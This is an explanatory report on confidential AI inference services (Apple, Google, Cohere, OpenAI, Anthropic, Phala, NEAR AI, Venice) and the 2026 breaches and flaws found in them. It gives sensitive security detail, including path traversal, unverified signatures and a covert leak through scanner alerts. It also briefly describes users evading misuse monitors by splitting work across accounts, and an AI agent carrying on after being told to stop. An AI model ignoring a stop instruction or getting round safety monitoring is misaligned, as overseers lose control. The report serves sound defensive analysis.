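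Apple pays people who find serious flaws. It set these maximum rewards in 2024 and has since extended the programme to the servers at Google.

| What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Runs any code with any permissions, remotely | $1,000,000 |
| Obtains request data outside the protected area, remotely | $250,000 |
| Obtains request data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
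| Runs software that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Finds data exposed through a configuration mistake | $50,000 |

### What outsiders have found

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) explains how its author, a researcher called Drinor, broke into the server software in Apple's research environment. When one of Apple's servers starts, its first program has full administrator rights. It downloads and unpacks the rest of the system before the normal protections are running. For some types of archive, the program added each file name to the path of its own folder without checking the name. A file whose name repeated the notation for "go up one folder" enough times could therefore be written almost anywhere on the disk.

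Two checks could have prevented this. One, a validation function, had an empty body in Apple's published source code. The other, a hash of each archive, was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. Drinor used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, including inference telemetry, to a machine he controlled.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker needs a privileged position in the network, and all releases before 5E290.3 are affected. Apple paid Drinor $150,000.

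The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so a phone could have verified the attestation and still sent its data to a vulnerable server. But Drinor found it with tools that Apple had given to the public, and verifiable transparency is meant to make such discoveries possible. His account covers servers with Apple chips and does not establish whether the version at Google uses the same code. A similar flaw could be more serious there, because Google operates the network around the servers.

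Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the protocol Apple describes, but found that some token checks were missing. Apple's servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. They also accepted a single-use token together with a long-lived token from another Mac, although Apple's documentation says the servers check that the two belong together.

The servers also failed to check the signature on the long-lived token, even though the published source code contains that check. Dittmar and colleagues think Apple had not activated it. This did not expose any prompts, and an attacker still needed a valid single-use token. But anyone relying on the source code alone would have wrongly concluded that the live servers checked the signature.

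They also found a value that links each single-use token to the device's long-lived token. Someone with both tokens and this value could tell which requests came from the same device. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple reduces the risk by sending all three only to the server that processes the request.

Apple also commissions outside audits of how it prepares and verifies servers, and publishes a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. The latest report listed in July 2026 covered the period to 30 April, before the announcement about Google. The auditor expressed no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. Neither the audits nor the two investigations cover the servers at Google.

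### The rollout by autumn 2026

Apple announced the version on Google's servers as a preview that would gradually gain the full set of protections over the summer. Apple did not specify which protections were missing at first.

In July, InfoQ reported that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's. Apple had not disclosed the regions, the capacity or the financial terms. It planned to publish an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year. As of 9 October, Apple had not posted about the service on its security research blog since the June announcement, so it had not announced there that all the protections were in place. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026), a guide updated on 26 September, describes the EU as excluded from the new Siri.

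Users may not be able to tell which company's servers handled a request. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked Apple what evidence would be available about this. The question had no reply as of 13 June, and the announcement does not contain an answer.

Apple's posts about the service don't say how many requests it handles or how much overhead it adds. The tests of Blackwell GPUs in the previous section suggest how much overhead confidential mode alone might add, but they do not include Apple's extra processes, the encryption for several servers or the relay. A platform could not use Apple's published information to estimate the cost of copying the design.

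On the maturity scale from the first section, Private Cloud Compute on Apple's own servers is at the highest level because it serves a major product and researchers can inspect and attack it. Based on the published evidence, the version on Google's servers is between a limited customer trial and general availability.

### Which model answered, and who wrote the verifier

Private Cloud Compute gives the phone strong evidence about privacy before any data leaves it, but weaker evidence about the model. On its own servers, Apple protects the model files against tampering the same way it protects the code, so an intruder should not be able to replace the weights unnoticed. Apple has not described how the servers at Google measure the weights. Since Apple controls the software that loads the weights, it could use a commitment such as Tinfoil's.

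However, Apple keeps the production weights secret, and its research environment offers only demonstration models. Even with a commitment, users would have to trust that the model Apple approved is the one it has publicly described.

Dittmar and colleagues therefore had to study the model through its answers. They modified Macs to send their own questions, and collected tokens from several devices because one long-lived token allowed only about 1,000 requests a day. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, they ran MMLU and a harder version of it. They repeated some of the questions, and the results stayed the same throughout, although a new model had been announced in January.

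With five worked examples in the prompt, the model scored noticeably lower on MMLU than Apple had reported. When asked to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's published results for 2024 and 2025. Dittmar and colleagues suggest that the differences came mainly from test settings, but they cannot rule out that Apple tested a different model from the one it served. They also found that the model answered moral dilemmas differently from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which they take as evidence that Apple trained its own model. This evidence is weak, because a system prompt or additional training could also change such answers. All these tests took place before the move to Google's servers.

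Apple can check Google better than its users can check Apple. Apple approves the software, and if it has a copy of the weights, it can rerun its own requests or send test questions to the servers at Google. Users depend on a checking program that Apple wrote and can change in any update. The transparency log would not reveal such a change, because it covers the software on the servers, not on the phone.

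Researchers can examine the program on the phone, as Dittmar and colleagues did, but it takes a lot of work. Apple's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code compiles to the program on the phone. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that Apple's custom and proprietary software would make outside audits much more complex. The system therefore protects users better against Google, or against a single dishonest Apple employee, than against a decision by Apple itself.

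The guarantees also cover only Apple's own service. Apple tells developers that when an app uses the same programming interface to send data to another company's model, such as one from Anthropic or Google, that company's data policies apply instead. Apple advises developers to tell users about this.

### Google's and WhatsApp's own private services

Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing have similar aims, but Google and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, each operate their own servers rather than depend on a rival's data centres. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes running Gemini models on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. InfoQ (2025) adds that key services run inside TEEs on AMD processors and that trusted servers attest one another before they exchange data. NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts of the system, including its transparency log and the relay that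 hides users' internet addresses. At launch, Google called its outside audit a first step and put deeper independent verification on its roadmap. The system's processing was originally only temporary, but Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces persistent storage that works across a user's devices, whereas Apple requires its servers to keep nothing after they answer. Because Meta operates WhatsApp's service, it would have been well placed to exploit the measurement gaps that Trail of Bits found there.

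## Private inference at Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic

Apple's users rely on Apple for the device, the server software and the model, but a company that buys access to a closed model often wants to keep its prompts from the model's developer. By December 2026, Cohere was selling a service that promises this, OpenAI was testing one with a few customers, and Anthropic had published a design for one.

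### Two secrets in one machine

Suppose the firm with the supplier's contract sends it to a closed model that the developer runs on a rented cloud server. The firm wants neither the developer nor the cloud company to read the contract. The developer wants to stop the cloud company from copying the model's weights. But the model can run only if the contract and the weights are both readable in the same enclave at once.

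Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the developer can withhold the key to its encrypted weights until attestation succeeds. The customer's program can check the same attestation before it sends the prompt.

Either side can therefore block the service by rejecting the software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what both sides must agree on beforehand, including the measured builds, the network connections the software may open, what it may log, and the rule for releasing keys. Customers with regulated data may also want a source code review, an outside audit, or a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the source and get identical files.

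Such an agreement is hard to maintain. Developers change their serving software often, and every change alters the measurement. The customer then has to review the new version, trust someone else's review or stop using the service. The source code may also reveal how the model is built and how the developer makes it run fast, so the developer has a reason to withhold the code the customer needs to review.

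In September 2026 the company OPAQUE proposed a standard for the developer's side of the agreement. Its Weight Custody Manifest ties a set of weights to approved hardware. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence, so it illustrated the checking procedure but didn't test it on reports from real chips. A developer that adopted the standard would still depend on those chips, which offer weak protection against someone who can open the server.

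### How Cohere's customers check a server

Cohere, a Canadian developer, gives each Model Vault customer a dedicated deployment instead of a shared one. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encrypted version went live on 16 September 2026. It runs in an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

Customers must call the encrypted service through a proxy, a small program they first install on their own machines, according to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*. A request takes the following path.

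1. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public key in its attestation.
2. The proxy fetches the public key and the attestation. It confirms that the hardware is genuine, that debugging is off and that the measurements match an approved policy.
3. The proxy also confirms that the public key belongs to the attested enclave. Without this step, a dishonest host could present a genuine attestation together with a key of its own, then read everything the customer sent.
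4. The proxy encrypts the contract to that key. The load balancer can see the model's name and the timing and size of the request, but not its contents.
5. The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer. If any check has failed, the proxy sends nothing.

The checks differ between the two kinds of processor, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation* and Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describe.

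| | AMD servers, on Microsoft's Azure | Intel servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the processor's evidence | The proxy, on the customer's machine | Intel Trust Authority, an online service run by Intel |
| Who examines the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's online service | NVIDIA's online service |
| What stops a host from replaying old evidence | A new random number from the proxy each time it fetches the key | A signed token that expires after a few minutes |
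| Outdated processor firmware | Must meet the policy's minimum version | Produces a warning, not a failure |

Cohere considers outdated Intel firmware acceptable in some cases (last row), depending on the known flaws, and advises customers with sensitive data to review it. A platform that wants to automate its checks would therefore have to write its own rule for when to stop sending requests.

For customers who don't want to simply trust Intel Trust Authority, Intel offers cryptographic evidence that the service ran unmodified code inside SGX enclaves. Cohere presents this as protection against a rogue operator of the service. But SGX is one of the technologies from which researchers extracted attestation keys in 2025, so this evidence isn't an independent safeguard against that kind of attack.

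Cohere's web application also shows a green shield for each encrypted model, but Cohere warns that the shield does not prove which environment served a particular request. Cohere runs a hosted version of the proxy for demonstrations. It is off by default and requires the customer to trust Cohere. A customer's engineers could easily build a test application on the hosted proxy and forget to replace it.

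### What the measurements cover

On AMD servers, Azure's firmware layer reports on the software above it through a virtual security chip. The chip records the operating system as it starts, including the command line that launches its core. The command line contains the root of a hash tree over the system disk, so if any file on the disk changed, the disk would no longer match the recorded value. Another record covers the rules for which containers (packaged programs) may run.

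The customer can compare these records with the policy that Cohere publishes in a public repository called Integritee. Each release of the policy has a digital signature and an entry in Rekor, a public transparency log. If Cohere approved a version that copied prompts, the release would appear in the log, but the proxy would still accept it. The log therefore helps only if somebody reads the code behind each release.

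Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers do not have to trust. This is fair for Cohere's engineers, who cannot get into a running enclave, but less accurate for the company, which writes the server software, the policy and the proxy that checks the software against the policy. A customer who always installs the latest proxy also accepts any change Cohere makes to the checks. Cohere advises customers to pin the proxy version in production and update when they choose.

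Customers get weaker evidence about the model than about the software. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* (August 2026 version) says that any change to the model changes the measurements. But Cohere's field-by-field guide for customers has no separate entry for the weights and doesn't explain how to match a measurement to a model's public weight files. A customer who runs an open model such as Gemma therefore has no documented way to confirm that the vault loaded Google's original weights rather than a quantised copy.

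Kerner found it unclear at the launch whether verification happened once or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy repeats the full check whenever the encryption key changes. Responses can also include an attestation certificate, which the customer can check and store. The documentation describes the certificate as identifying the environment that served the response, but not as containing a fingerprint of the prompt or the answer. The customer can be confident that the answer came from the enclave, because no other machine could have read the request, but a saved certificate would not prove this to a court or an auditor.

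### The promised source code

Kerner reported in September that Cohere planned to release the full serving stack as open source so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. In early December, Cohere's documentation described the server image, the container rules and the inference software as open source and reproducibly built. Taken literally, this means Cohere has released the stack as planned.

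Cohere's description of the software inside the enclave as open source in December is weak evidence that the full stack is public, because Cohere used the same wording in August, before the launch and before Kerner reported the release as a plan. The repository named in Cohere's customer instructions contains the approved measurements, which are only useful to someone who can also rebuild the software. Before relying on the claim, a platform should ask Cohere for the exact source of the version it will use, compile it and compare the result with the published policy.

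Even a complete release would leave gaps because, as Cohere acknowledges, some low-level firmware and virtual devices from the chip makers and the cloud platform are closed source.

### Small models at the usual price

Every model in the encrypted service runs on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*. At 16 bits per weight, 80 GB holds at most 40 billion weights, with no space left for anything else. The list includes open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral. Cohere's own models on the list are mostly for search, document reading and speech recognition, plus a small code model and models customised for individual clients. Cohere's larger Command models are not on the list, so a customer would probably use another developer's open model for general text.

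In that case, nobody has to keep the weights secret, which is the most difficult part of the arrangement. Cohere's service is good evidence that a company can sell attested inference to other companies, but much weaker evidence that a developer will put its most valuable closed model into the same arrangement.

Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* lists the United States as the only region, with Canada and the European Union to follow. At launch, Cohere told Kerner that the encrypted version cost the same as the ordinary one. Customers pay by the GPU-hour, so they still pay for any slowdown. Cohere calls the slowdown "modest" but gives no figure. If the vault's throughput fell by the 15% to 17% that Wang, Waqas and Smith measured on an H100, each token would cost about 18% to 20% more at full load.

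Cohere lists side channels and attacks that require "deep physical access", such as probing the chip, among the remaining risks. The attacks of 2025 required less access, only enough to attach a cheap device to the memory bus. On the AMD servers, however, Microsoft rather than Cohere has that access.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI presented Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. On 25 November, chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, so OpenAI's engineers cannot read them while the model runs. OpenAI labels the product "alpha", offers a preview through its API, and lets interested companies register.

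OpenAI is still adding confidential computing capacity and has not given a date for general availability. It hasn't published a price either, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes. The slowdown from confidential computing is also hard to estimate, because OpenAI wants to offer its most capable models this way. Each of these may need several servers, and the published tests of NVIDIA's confidential mode cover no more than one.

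OpenAI promises that customers can verify the controls, but the value of that promise depends on how much it publishes. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) says an outside auditor needs the source code, fingerprints of the compiled software, and public logs of what ran and when. The auditor then looks for any place where the host could change what software runs, or what that software can access, without altering the attestation. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has released these materials or says which processors it uses. Private Inference is a limited customer trial, and its guarantees currently rest more on OpenAI's description than on outside scrutiny.

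### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's contribution so far is a white paper, *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the research company Pattern Labs. The paper divides the problem into protecting the customer's data and protecting the model. Both protections rely on trusted virtual machines, which are isolated and attested like Cohere's.

A developer can protect its model weights without protecting customers' prompts, or the reverse. If Anthropic protected only its weights, a cloud company could not steal the model, but Anthropic could still read every prompt. A customer who hears that a developer uses confidential computing should therefore ask whether it protects the weights, the prompts or both.

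Miller's November 2026 survey of private inference mentions a live test at OpenAI but only the white paper at Anthropic. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which, according to 凤凰网, customers store their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. This controls who can read the data after the model has answered, but it doesn't hide the prompt from Anthropic while the model is running. The trusted virtual machine design that would do so therefore still exists only on paper.

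### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a reason to want access to prompts, because they need to find customers who use their models for things like cyberattacks. A filter can examine each request as it arrives and keep nothing. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that the most serious misuse may only show across several requests. An attacker can test the safeguards repeatedly, divide the work among several accounts or present each step as routine research. An AI agent can also go wrong gradually, for example by carrying on after the user has told it to stop.

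Anthropic at first dealt with this by keeping the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton then restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's replacement for that rule is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring sends warnings directly to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. Anthropic aimed to make it fully available later in the autumn, at no charge beyond what customers pay their cloud providers for storage and traffic.

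OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's own infrastructure or, encrypted with keys the customer controls, on OpenAI's. An automated system examines related requests together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can restrict the account based on that information, and the customer can share the content to appeal.

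The scanner looks for patterns in the text, so it needs access to the unencrypted data. In August, OpenAI promised that its personnel would not see the content. It did not explain how a customer could check this and left the technical details to a white paper, which has since appeared. Customers need the same evidence about the scanner as about the model server: an attestation of the software and a way for someone outside OpenAI to find out what that software does.

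Even a legitimate-looking signal can leak information. Suppose it has 16 categories and four severity levels (invented figures), so each alert carries one of 64 values, or 6 bits. A malicious scanner would need more than 6,600 alerts to send out a 5,000-character contract at 8 bits per character, which the customer would notice. But one alert is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the contract mentions a particular company. To rule this out, the customer has to know the scanner's rules, but OpenAI has a good reason to keep them secret, because people who want to misuse the model could study them. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent auditor read the rules but not publish them.

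False alarms are also harder to resolve. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts misuse the model, and that the scanner flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag 90 guilty accounts and 999 innocent ones. Normally, a reviewer could read the flagged conversations and clear most of the innocent customers within minutes, but with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has to wait for customers to share their data. A law firm or hospital may not be allowed to share it, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

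OpenAI names coordination across accounts as one of the risks, but if the accounts belong to different customers who each hold their own keys, a scanner cannot compare their requests unless they all give it access. In its August description, OpenAI does not explain how it would link such accounts.

The rule that no employee sees the content has one exception. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention. If the same exception applies to Private Inference, the software in the enclave needs a way to send flagged images out, and an auditor would have to make sure that nothing else can leave that way.

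In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are especially awkward because OpenAI will want to change the scanner within hours when attackers find a way around it, while customers and auditors need time to examine the new version. Apple puts speed ahead of inspection by letting phones trust a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can read it. A misuse scanner would probably need a similar compromise.

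Attestation can also give customers evidence that a safety filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail*, from March 2026, proposes a way to do this for a named filter. A company that lets another firm's AI agent deal with its customers could use such evidence to check the firm's safety claims without seeing how the agent works. But a filter can run as promised and still let a harmful answer through, and a dishonest operator has plenty of opportunity to search for answers that its own filter misses.

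## The November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

Smaller companies were selling attested inference before Cohere launched its encrypted service. In November 2026 two of them, Phala and NEAR AI, reported that attackers had broken into their systems. The same month, a researcher reported a weakness in the encryption of a third company, Venice. None of these cases involved a physical attack or a flaw in a chip.

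### The hosts behind OpenRouter

The reseller OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from more than 80 hosts (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Miller estimates that it handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day and sends 0.5% or less of them, at most about 125 billion, to TEE hosts. During the month that ended on 11 November, Phala alone handled between 40 and 75 billion tokens daily, and most of its traffic came from OpenRouter.

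Phala rents out confidential GPUs and sells access to open models that run on them. Phala's *Trusted AI* lists an H200 from $4.40 an hour. NEAR AI sells a similar service, which the browser company Brave uses for its assistant, Leo. Venice is a reseller whose encrypted models run on machines at NEAR AI or Phala. All three depend on dstack, open-source software for running programs in confidential virtual machines, so a flaw in dstack could affect all of them.

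These companies use attestation to support a promise of zero data retention (ZDR), which other hosts make without evidence. Under ZDR, a host does not store prompts or answers after finishing a request. A TEE host can write that policy into public source code and attest that its server runs this code.

### Two million planted secrets

Planting bait in a prompt can sometimes reveal who read it, which comparing answers cannot do. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes such a test by the industrial security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

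*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds of fake secret: a key to an empty account on Amazon's AWS cloud, a password for remote login, a unique web address, and a reference to a private code repository. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would record any attempt to use it. If someone used a secret, Moore knew that a person or program had read that prompt.

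If nobody used a secret, he learned much less, because a thief can copy prompts without ever trying the keys in them. Sending many prompts helps catch a thief who tries only a few of the keys. If the thief tried one stolen key in a hundred (an invented figure), 300 stolen keys would give a 95% chance that at least one was used.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Attackers had broken into at least three providers, starting in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests had the zero data retention (ZDR) setting turned on. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, which suggests that one attacker had access to both.

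In the largest breach, the attacker took every test request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, a couple of hundred in all, and tried some of the keys in them within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. A host that decrypts prompts at this point, before passing them to an enclave, would have lost them too, so prompts have to stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests.

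Data also leaked without a break-in on one marketplace for inference, where sellers offered the lowest prices and used request logging to collect what customers sent. One planted key reached that marketplace through a separate router that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could explain inflated token counts like those Wu and colleagues measured.

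A Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The program that opened these addresses also opened ones from prompts that Dragos sent to American hosts selling the lab's models. A customer who chooses a host for its location may therefore still be sending data to the developer.

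In another case, Dragos sent a prompt containing a planted address. Somebody posted the address in a workplace chat 24 days later, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the address, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

Rašić's argument that hosts broke their promises and there was no security breach fits the marketplace sellers well, but not the three providers that had intruders. A host can intend to keep a zero data retention (ZDR) promise and still lose data to an intruder while processing a request.

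### OpenRouter's removals and the companies' replies

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model). Losing eligibility excludes an endpoint from requests that require ZDR but does not by itself stop it from serving other requests. OpenRouter withdrew eligibility from some of the 125 as a precaution, so not all of them necessarily leaked data. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

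OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, relying on a post on X, writes that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. These may not be the three providers that Dragos found had been breached. Miller's list does not include Together, which has published a notice about prompts that leaked in June and July.

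MiniMax, a Chinese developer, replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and automatically opened some of those addresses. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses from its security logs. It reports no sign that prompts or answers otherwise reached third parties in the requests it checked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

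OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continuously. The bait, like test questions, works only if hosts cannot recognise it. OpenRouter is also tracing where hosts forward requests, and will require validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status.

### Phala: a server in bypass mode

Phala sells only TEE-based inference, so its customers might have expected the hardware to protect their prompts from an intruder. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without its usual protections. The attacker also needed access to Phala's network and got it through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

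Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned Phala about similar problems in which production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

OpenRouter sent Phala no traffic after 11 November. Phala published a preliminary incident report, which OpenRouter's announcement links to, and later a detailed one.

An earlier incident at Phala also left the hardware intact. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the company fixed a flaw on 1 June 2026 that had let an attacker change the set-up of other customers' confidential virtual machines. The attacker replaced a start-up script with one that copied the customers' secrets. Phala said that the attestation chain was unaffected and that machines using its blockchain-based key service were safe.

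The blockchain-based service probably made a difference because it releases keys only to set-ups on a public list, and an altered script would have produced an unlisted set-up. If so, the hardware on the affected machines may have measured the attacker's script correctly, but no check blocked the release of the secrets when the measurement changed.

### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the enclave

NEAR AI was using a TEE and its attestation was valid, but a flaw in SGLang allowed an outsider to run code on the server. SGLang is open-source software that many hosts use to serve models, and NEAR AI ran it inside its enclaves. Hardware isolation does not stop an attacker who takes control of a program that is meant to run inside the enclave.

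NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, lists what the attacker reached.

| Data | Extent | Inside the TEE? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in progress on one server, including confidential ones | The attacker could have read them on 8 November | Yes |
| Names, email addresses and some billing details | About 100 users of a discontinued chat service | Not stated |
| Chat history, settings and logs | 18 AI agents on an older system | No |
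| API keys in logs | Two customers | Not stated |

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened users' stored chats or the files they had uploaded. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to the SGLang project. It also promised to examine the serving software as rigorously as the enclave.

The report attributes the break-in to SGLang, but Miller places more of the responsibility on NEAR AI. The attacker used a control function that SGLang's developers meant administrators to protect with a password, which NEAR AI had never set. The function should still have been unreachable from outside, but a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker's request through. Miller dates the attack to 6–8 November.

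A customer who checked the attestation during those days would have found nothing wrong. NEAR AI had launched exactly the software it had published, and the attacker's code entered later through a running program, so the launch measurement did not change.

### Venice: the key for the answer

Cohere's proxy, described in the previous section, checks that the key it uses to encrypt a prompt belongs to the enclave. The enclave also needs to check that the key it uses to encrypt the answer belongs to the customer.

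In Venice's system, the customer's key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrites that field on every request. Security researcher KTibow reported that a Venice insider, or an intruder on Venice's servers, could therefore substitute a different key and read the answers. An answer can reveal much of the prompt, especially if it is a summary. KTibow added that whoever controlled the connection could get the model to repeat the earlier conversation.

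The enclave's attestation would be correct throughout, and the model server would work as intended. The weakness is in the message format, which NEAR AI designed and Phala kept for older clients. KTibow's report describes what an insider could do but is not evidence that anyone has stolen data this way.

### What a strict client could have prevented

If the firm with the supplier's contract had used a client that sends nothing unless every check succeeds, the client should have withheld the contract from Phala. This assumes that the client examined the breached server itself and that its list of approved set-ups excluded developer modes. A customer using OpenRouter's ordinary interface had little chance to protect a contract this way, because OpenRouter would already have received it in readable form and chosen the host.

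At NEAR AI, the strict client would have sent the contract to the compromised server because the server was running approved software. Only safer software could have prevented this. At Venice, the client would have encrypted the contract to a genuine enclave, but the summary could still have gone to someone else.

A correct attestation, safe software and a client that refuses to send data when verification fails are therefore separate requirements. Attestation establishes which software started, but auditors have to judge whether that software protects the data. Neither attestation nor an audit helps a customer whose client sends the prompt despite a failed check.

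*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry of TEE services that Miller also maintains, describes a strict client for NEAR AI called hermes-agent. For each model, the client has a fixed list of approved software, operating system images and keys. The list matters because, as of May 2026, NEAR AI's own gateway accepted any Intel confidential machine with up-to-date firmware, whatever software it ran. The client also compares the name of the model it requested with the name of the one being served. On 5 May 2026, this check revealed that the service was running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B when the client had requested DeepSeek-V3.1.

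The check also has to be complete. According to the registry, a verification program that Phala published read the signed statements from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures. A client that relied on the program could have accepted a forged statement.

Refusing by default is inconvenient because whenever NEAR AI changes its software, hermes-agent stops sending prompts until somebody has reviewed and approved the new version. NEAR AI released dozens of versions between July and November, more than one a week. A large platform would need reviewers who could keep up, or another host to use when they fell behind.

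Emergency fixes make the problem worse. A strict client at first rejects the repaired SGLang server because its measurement is new, but still accepts the vulnerable version, which remains on the client's approved list. The platform therefore has to withdraw old approvals as quickly as it grants new ones.

### Who had checked the software

According to Miller, the only professional audit of the software behind these services was zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. He also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers its service. Apple, by contrast, offers up to a million dollars for reporting a serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute.

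By contrast, Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised the service's privacy model, all of which Meta has patched. An audit does not guarantee that no flaws remain, but this one took place while Meta could still change the system without putting customers at risk.

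Volunteers do much of the checking at the smaller companies. The most thorough example is teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and has reviewed every version of the server software since July. It found in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy separated those functions from outside requests. By its own account, it missed both steps of the attack, which were the function that could run an attacker's code and the bug in the proxy.

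Setting a password would have been worthwhile even if nobody found a way to reach those functions. A contracted auditor could have made the password a condition of approval, but teemoon could only publish its findings and hope that NEAR AI acted on them.

Four volunteer reviews since March had also missed the weakness at Venice. Miller wrote one, and Juraj Bednar, who built a program to encrypt requests to Venice, wrote two. The reviews all covered the same code, so they were likely to miss the same flaws. If they had been independent, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time.

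Phala's and NEAR AI's services are at general availability on the five-level maturity scale, since anyone can buy them and inspect the evidence. Both companies have published more of their software than Cohere had clearly published by December. But few professionals have read the public code, and the services have not had the sustained outside scrutiny that the highest level requires.

### Miller's staged ratings

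Miller's registry combines an automatic test with a human verdict. Every day a program requests attestation evidence for each listed model. It checks, for example, that Intel's report is valid, that the GPU has its own attestation, that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine, and that the evidence is fresh.

Before giving a verdict, reviewers also check what the program cannot, including whether anyone can reproduce the measured software from its source, whether customers are told about upgrades, and whether the operator has left itself a way in. A service with a serious failure on this checklist is at Stage 0. At Stage 1, a careful client must be able to detect changes by the operator. These were the verdicts in May 2026.

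| Service | Stage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with a strict client | 1 | Changes to the approved software appear on a public blockchain |
| Tinfoil | 1 | Settings that the operator can change do not affect the path of the prompt |
| Phala's models, sold through RedPill | 0 | Developer versions of the operating system let the operator log in |
| Chutes' models, sold through RedPill | 0 | The evidence omits the GPU's attestation and the software's fingerprint |
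| Venice | 0 to 1 | Its infrastructure depends on the host, and its instructions for AI agents leave out standard checks |

The automatic test is a poor guide without the verdicts. Only one of the 22 models in that snapshot passed every required check. Some failed because a server did not respond or no longer offered the model. Tinfoil's service was at Stage 1, but none of its models passed because the program obtained no usable evidence from them. The program also inherited the fault in Phala's verifier, so it did not check the signatures on NVIDIA's and Intel's statements.

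Phala's Stage 0 rating was a useful warning six months before the breach. Every Phala model on RedPill was running in production on a developer version of the operating system, which let the operator log in. Phala could have removed that login by switching to the normal version. The login may not be the same fault as the bypass mode in November, but a platform that had excluded Stage 0 services would have avoided Phala.

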